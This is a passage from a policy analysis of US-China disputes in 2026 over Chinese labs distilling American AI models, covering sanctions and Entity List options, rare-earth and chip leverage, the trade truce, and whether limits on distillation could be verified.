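Moonshot is probably the most vulnerable to an Entity List designation. It seems to get at least half its computing power from abroad, and data centers in Southeast Asia might stop serving it to protect their own supply of Nvidia chips. Zhipu kept renting after it was listed, but that was before the November rule gave data centers more reason to check their customers.

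DeepSeek would lose less because it grew with money from its founder's hedge fund instead of American investors, and it gives away its models. A US official said in February 2026 that the company had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. If that is true, another license requirement would affect DeepSeek less than better enforcement of the existing one.

MiniMax is more exposed to financial sanctions. It earns most of its revenue outside mainland China, and blocking sanctions would probably cut it off from American app stores and card payments. An investment ban would stop Americans from buying its shares while it is losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Z.ai would lose American investors too, and the ban would be a new penalty for it.

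Alibaba has the most to lose from every one of these measures because its shares trade in New York, it runs a cloud business abroad, and it has suppliers and customers all over the world. But Americans own many of its shares and sell goods through its sites, so blocking sanctions would hurt them badly too. The United States has never imposed such sanctions even on Huawei. A threat to impose them on Alibaba is therefore hard to believe. A ban on renting it American cloud computing would do Americans less harm and be more credible.

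Smaller labs are easier to punish, but blocking them would still affect American users of their models. Payments, hosting and licenses could become illegal. Anysphere, for example, would need to know whether it could keep selling a coding tool built on Moonshot's base model. Just Security recommends general licenses, which permit whole categories of dealings, and time for companies to wind down their contracts.

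### Bessent's threat and what followed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made the most direct threat so far, of sanctions and listings for covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks that "cross the line into IP theft" (International Business Times, *American AI Companies Have Accused Chinese Counterparts Of Stealing*, 21 July 2026).

Making the threat conditional on theft weakens it, because the Entity List does not require theft and most of what the labs did may not meet the legal definition. A lab trying to comply would not know whether to stop using false accounts, stop recovering hidden reasoning or stop all training on the outputs of American models. In its follow-up memo, IAPS had asked the White House to name the powers it intended to use and explain how it would enforce them. Bessent named two tools but set no deadline and did not say what a company could do to avoid them.

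The US had still not listed or sanctioned anyone over distillation by mid-November. Zhou found no such cases in October, and Hansen was still calling for listings a month later. BIS listed Megaspeed on 23 November, but for suspected chip diversion. Anthropic's published totals end in July, so they cannot show whether the threat reduced distillation in the meantime.

Washington had the authority to act. In June, a month before Bessent's threat, the administration held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies. Chinese labs know this, which gives them reason to think a penalty is unlikely.

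## Trade bargaining and Chinese retaliation

In June 2026, the administration held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, although it had the legal power to do so. The difficulty was that China would probably retaliate against Americans who had nothing to gain from a weaker DeepSeek, such as carmakers, farmers or Boeing. OpenAI and Anthropic stood to gain, but they do not sell their models in China, so Beijing has little business of theirs to restrict. Officials who apply the listing rules need only find that a company threatens US interests, but the president also has to answer for the harm that retaliation would do to other Americans.

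### What each side can withhold

China's strongest source of leverage is rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Its control over them comes more from refining than from mining. The metals are so chemically similar that separating them takes hundreds of solvent treatments, and few companies outside China do this on a large scale. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The International Energy Agency put China's share of the strongest finished magnets at 94 percent in 2024. Electric cars, wind turbines and missiles use these rare-earth magnets, and small amounts of dysprosium or terbium, both rare earths, keep them working at high temperatures.

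By withholding rare earths, Beijing can halt production worth far more than the exports it gives up. The US Geological Survey estimates that the United States imported only about $170 million worth of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, not counting finished magnets. But a carmaker can't finish a car without the magnets in its motors, and Ford stopped a Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 because it had run short of them.

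China also produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium, which goes into radar and power electronics. A 2024 order in principle bars sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, but China has suspended it until 27 January 2027 (People's Daily Online, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

The strongest American levers are AI chips and chip-design software. The United States also bought $439 billion of Chinese goods in 2024, before the trade war escalated, and sold China $144 billion, so American tariffs can reach about three times as much trade as Chinese tariffs can.

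China offsets part of this imbalance by choosing which American goods to buy. It bought about 27 million tons of American soybeans in 2024, roughly half of US soybean exports, and has promised to buy at least 25 million tons in 2026. At $400 a ton, the promised purchases are worth about $10 billion. MiniMax's revenue outside mainland China was $70.8 million in the first half of 2026. At that rate, cancelling about 1.4 percent of the promised soybeans could cost American farmers as much revenue in a year as MiniMax would lose if all its foreign customers left.

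Both sides have suspended many of their measures but not all of them.

| Measure | Held by | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on advanced AI chips, including rented ones | US | In force, and tightened on 19 November |
| Affiliates Rule | US | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
| Export licenses for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | China | In force since April 2025 |
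| Controls on five more rare earths, related technology and some foreign-made goods | China | Paused until 10 January |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | China | Paused until 27 January |
| Trade restrictions on 16 American organizations on one list and 11 on another | China | Paused until about 10 January |
| Promised purchases of US farm goods | China | Soybeans on schedule, other goods far behind |

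China's leverage from minerals should weaken over time, as US leverage from chips will if Huawei succeeds. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to finance a large magnet plant for MP Materials, the main American rare earth producer, which expects to start it up in 2028. Washington has a reason to postpone a confrontation until plants like this are running, and Beijing has a similar reason while its own chip factories are unfinished.

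### How the Affiliates Rule became a bargaining item

In April 2025, China retaliated against Trump's new tariffs by requiring licenses to export the seven rare earths. The resulting shortages soon threatened factories in the United States and Europe, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026). The two governments agreed in Geneva in May to cut tariffs, but shipments of rare-earth magnets remained slow. The United States responded by cutting off sales of chip-design software to China, then restored them in early July after China promised to approve exports faster. Both governments had learned that they could get a concession by withholding something the other could not replace.

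BIS put the Affiliates Rule into effect on 29 September. On 9 October China announced its broadest controls yet, which for the first time covered goods made outside China. Under the Commerce Ministry's notice 61, a foreign manufacturer could need a Chinese license if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of a product's value. Washington had long used the same method to control foreign chips made with American technology. The ministry would have reviewed case by case any uses in the most advanced chips and in AI research with military potential.

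Chinese officials presented the October controls as a response to American measures, including the Affiliates Rule. American officials replied that Beijing must have prepared the controls earlier. That seems likely, because China announced them only ten days after the Affiliates Rule, and most of those days fell within a Chinese national holiday. But Beijing could have drafted the controls in advance and still waited for a provocation before using them.

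The dispute spread to the car industry through Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule covered Nexperia too. The day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government assumed emergency powers over the company, citing management failures. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers as far away as Mexico had to cut production.

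Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. China would suspend the October controls worldwide, allow Nexperia's exports, drop its retaliatory tariffs and end investigations of American chip companies. It would also buy soybeans and restrict the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The United States would cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points, suspend new port fees on Chinese ships and pause for a year the Affiliates Rule, which had been in force for six weeks.

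The White House also claimed that China's new general licenses would amount to removing every mineral control it had imposed since 2023. But the April 2025 licensing system is still in force, and rare-earth shipments remain far below their earlier level, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. China can restrict supply without formally breaking the truce, because its officials decide how quickly to approve each license.

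In November 2026 both sides extended their suspensions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the American pause from 9 November to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) gives the same end date for the Chinese pause. BIS offers no security argument for the delay, which suggests that the rule's future now depends on the trade talks. By suspending the rule, Washington has set aside the measure that would do most to make a listing effective.

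### Distillation in the diplomacy of 2026

Distillation became a diplomatic issue in April 2026. The Kratsios memo came out on 23 April, three weeks before Trump was due in Beijing to seek economic concessions. The next day, the State Department cabled American diplomats worldwide, instructing them to raise the extraction of US models with their host governments, according to The East is Read's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. Washington also protested to Beijing directly.

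The summit went ahead in May. China promised to buy $17 billion in US farm products per year through 2028 and approved an initial order for 200 Boeing aircraft (Commersant, *China to buy 17 bil in US farm products per year*). The two governments set up a Board of Trade to manage trade in non-sensitive goods. China promised only to address American concerns about rare earth shortages. Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, called rare earths the real test of the deal because buying crops and aircraft is comparatively simple.

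The leaders also agreed to hold government talks on AI, which AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) called a significant outcome of the summit. Before those talks began, Commerce officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at the July meetings in Chengdu and warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it was theft, AsiaOne reported. The Chinese officials made no concrete commitments.

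The public exchanges were harsher. After Kratsios accused Moonshot and Bessent threatened sanctions, China's Commerce Ministry promised on 27 July to take "all measures necessary" against actions that substantially harmed Chinese interests. On 9 September, the day after the NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory, the ministry said it would "resolutely take countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It named no specific countermeasures, and it offered talks in the same statement.

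Those talks took place later that month, during trade consultations in New York and Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called them candid and constructive. When Xi visited Washington a few days later, the two governments agreed to create a channel to handle AI-related incidents, but the summit produced no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The governments also extended the trade truce to 10 January 2027.

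Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they talked for about an hour. China's Foreign Ministry said afterwards that they would draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", a phrase from the May summit, but it gave no details. The Chinese summary left out the truce, rare earths and chip controls. Neither government announced any limit on distillation.

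Negotiators now expect to settle the truce's future around the G20 summit in Miami in December. Scott Kennedy of the think tank CSIS told Ganglani that the leaders might bargain up to the January deadline.

### The Chinese position

The ministry argues that distillation is a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and that it helps poorer countries share in the benefits of AI. American companies also distill Chinese models, which Chinese labs publish for anyone to use. The ministry therefore considers it a double standard to call distillation an attack when a Chinese company does it. It also calls American companies' terms of use, especially their broad geographic restrictions, an abuse of market power, and says US security agencies are now helping to enforce those terms.

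Some of this is right. Nvidia has published reasoning models trained partly on answers from DeepSeek's R1, and the agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate. But DeepSeek's license for R1 expressly allows distillation, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict it. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes a similar mistake when it cites Cursor's Composer 2 as a case of Americans distilling Chinese models. Cursor's developer, Anysphere, built Composer 2 on Moonshot's published parameters, which is not distillation.

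The ministry has a stronger point about geographic restrictions, because a Chinese lab can't legitimately buy Claude even for work unrelated to training a competitor. That helps explain why the resellers exist, but it doesn't justify using stolen payment cards. In its July and September statements, the ministry does not discuss false accounts, which are the best-documented part of the American case.

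In July the ministry also denied that Chinese models relied on distillation, pointing to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. This argument has the same weakness as the Moonshot employee's reply about Kimi K3, since a lab can add a teacher model's answers late in training. The Fudan article concedes more. It argues that distillation cannot replace Chinese innovations in model design, but predicts that the American measures will raise labs' costs late in training and leave them short of high-quality synthetic data. If so, the labs do get something valuable from American models.

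Beijing could not easily agree to condemn distillation, because its own industrial policy promotes it as a way to put cheap AI into factories. But the Shanghai Jiao Tong team that trained a student model on o1's answers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. That gives Beijing a reason to depend less on American models, but not to help Washington police their distillation.

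### China's draft controls on AI exports

On 16 October China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website, app or API. Already published technology would be exempt, and future open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The Commerce Ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

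The draft would give Beijing new leverage by letting officials delay licenses for future versions of the models that companies such as Airbnb run on their own servers. Delays would also hurt Chinese labs, which win users abroad by publishing their models, and would weaken the ministry's claim that China supports openness while the United States hoards technology. The draft therefore looks more useful as a threat than as a penalty, though officials may also want to use it to keep Chinese advances from reaching foreign rivals.

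### Whether trade dependence deters Washington

The events of 2025 and 2026 support two opposing readings. One is that China's hold on rare earths has made American penalties unlikely. The administration paused the Affiliates Rule in exchange for minerals, left DeepSeek off the Entity List and took no public action on Bessent's threat of sanctions. The published terms of the truce contain no American promise to stop listing Chinese companies, so the administration seems to have held back because of how Beijing might retaliate.

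The other reading is that Washington will act when it wants to. If it were simply afraid of retaliation, it would have waited to issue the chip rule. Instead it issued the rule days before the Shenzhen meeting, with the truce due to expire in less than two months. The rule could harm Chinese AI more than listing DeepSeek would, because it threatens access to the rented chips that Moonshot and others need for training.

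China's response was mild. Ganglani reports that the Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction". On 24 November, five days after the rule took effect, the ministry extended its suspension of the ban on gallium and the other minerals. It could have let the ban return four days later and blamed the Americans. Beijing apparently valued the truce more than retaliating against the rule.

That restraint may not last. Existing data centers have until 17 February to get their licenses, so Beijing will settle the truce before the rule takes full effect. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that China has learned to fulfill its promises step by step. China is on track to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026 but has bought only a fraction of the other farm goods. Beijing can further slow these purchases and its mineral licensing without announcing any retaliation.

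American politics also helps explain the timing. Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia that month over a relationship with a woman whom US intelligence reportedly believes to be a Chinese spy, and Reuters links the administration's push to close chip loopholes to the scandal. Members of both parties in Congress were demanding a harder line. Inaction had become politically riskier for Trump, at least temporarily, so this one rule is weak evidence that he would sanction Alibaba in an ordinary month.

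The history of the Affiliates Rule suggests that Washington may act during a truce partly to have something to trade. BIS issued the chip rule as an interim final rule, as it had the Affiliates Rule, and could suspend it just as quickly. If the administration keeps the rule through the January negotiations, that will be good evidence that Washington treats computing power as a security matter outside the trade talks. If the administration suspends it in return for rare earths, Chinese labs will have more reason to wait out American measures than to change their behavior.

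For now, trade dependence seems to affect which tools Washington uses more than whether it acts. Measures that work through data centers in Malaysia or account checks in California have gone ahead, but measures that name a major Chinese AI developer have not, except for Zhipu's listing in January 2025, before the trade war. This pattern fits the goal of slowing Chinese AI better than that of stopping distillation, because a threat must name a lab and be believable to change the lab's conduct.

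### Whether a limit on distillation could be verified

A ban on distillation would be impossible to police, and China would not sign one. Negotiators would do better to target the false accounts, stolen credentials and recovery of hidden reasoning that labs use to get access. The Chinese officials in Chengdu offered to act only against theft of intellectual property, but little of what the labs did clearly qualifies as theft under American law. An agreement would therefore be more effective if it listed the forbidden conduct without using the word "theft".

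Inspecting the labs would reveal little even if China allowed it. Inspectors can count missiles and large clusters of chips, but distillation data is easy to hide. The 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI considers enough to distill R1 take up roughly 16 gigabytes as plain text, which a lab could move out of the building on a memory card.

American companies could instead watch their own traffic, but a fall in what they detect need not mean a fall in distillation. The detected volume is

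$$D = dV$$

where $V$ is the true number of exchanges and $d$ is the share that the companies detect. Suppose Chinese labs make 100 million exchanges in a quarter and the companies detect 80 percent of them. If the labs hide better and the companies then detect only 20 percent, the reported figure drops from 80 million to 20 million, although the labs have changed nothing. A promise to cut distillation by some percentage would reward concealment as much as compliance.

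Narrower promises would be easier to check. An American company could give Chinese regulators details of a network of fraudulent accounts and see whether the network's operators lost their payment services and hosting within, say, 30 days. The new channel for AI incidents might carry such requests, though neither government has said it will. The companies would have to reveal some of their evidence, which could help distillers avoid detection. Fingerprints in models' answers could supplement these checks, but a match would not show whether a lab had broken the agreement or bought old conversation logs.

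Xi and President Obama reached a similar agreement in September 2015, after Washington had threatened sanctions. They promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported the next year that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline had started before the agreement, and some hackers may have become harder to detect. The agreement may have reduced the hacking for a time, but it did not end it, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

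A lab can also choose to restrict distillation itself. ByteDance banned its staff from distilling rivals' models in 2023, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, and Anthropic has not accused it of distillation. Its Doubao app still had 345 million monthly users by March, more than Qwen and DeepSeek combined. ByteDance had a particular reason to be careful because TikTok made it vulnerable to American regulators. Its models have done less well on benchmarks than in the market, and the ban may be one cause. Outsiders can't check whether staff obeyed the ban, and ByteDance reportedly got access to Claude through overseas entities for purposes other than distillation.

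Any agreement would also need an American concession. Washington could promise not to blacklist a lab that cooperates, but that would matter little to a lab that faces chip limits either way. Allowing Chinese companies to buy American models legally, with monitoring, would address one of Beijing's complaints. Resuming the sale of more advanced chips would be a much larger concession that would give up some of the American lead in return for a promise nobody can fully verify. The two governments seem able to agree on a modest exchange of information about fraud, but not on a comprehensive limit on distillation.

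### What allies could add

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called for a response that includes "allied nations", CyberScoop reports. Allies could help most with slowing Chinese AI as a whole. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment. China would find chipmaking machines much harder to replace than answers from Claude. The MATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on the same day as the bill on model theft, aims to bring allies' export controls into line with American ones.

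Allies could also reduce the damage from Chinese retaliation. Japan began seeking other suppliers after China held back rare earths in a 2010 dispute over islands, and it invested in the Australian producer Lynas the following year. Its dependence on China for rare earths fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the next decade or so. American companies could buy from the same suppliers, and new refineries would be easier to finance if several governments promised to buy their output. Japan's experience suggests that developing other sources takes many years and still leaves China the largest supplier.

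Allies can do less against distillation itself. Japan and European countries could prosecute resellers, share evidence of fraud and refuse to host relay servers, but those servers are most concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore. They also have less reason to join in, because few of them have a leading model to protect and their carmakers depend on Chinese magnets as much as American carmakers do. European governments have already seen in the Nexperia case that a dispute over American listing rules can disrupt their factories.

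Washington has made cooperation harder by restricting its allies too. The export controls of June 2026 temporarily cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models, including those in friendly countries. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a Global Times article, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined in September to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model for testing before release. Global Times has a strong incentive to emphasize disputes between Washington and its allies. Still, allied governments are more likely to help protect American models if they can count on using them. Washington could offer guaranteed access in return for action against resellers and tighter controls on chipmaking tools.
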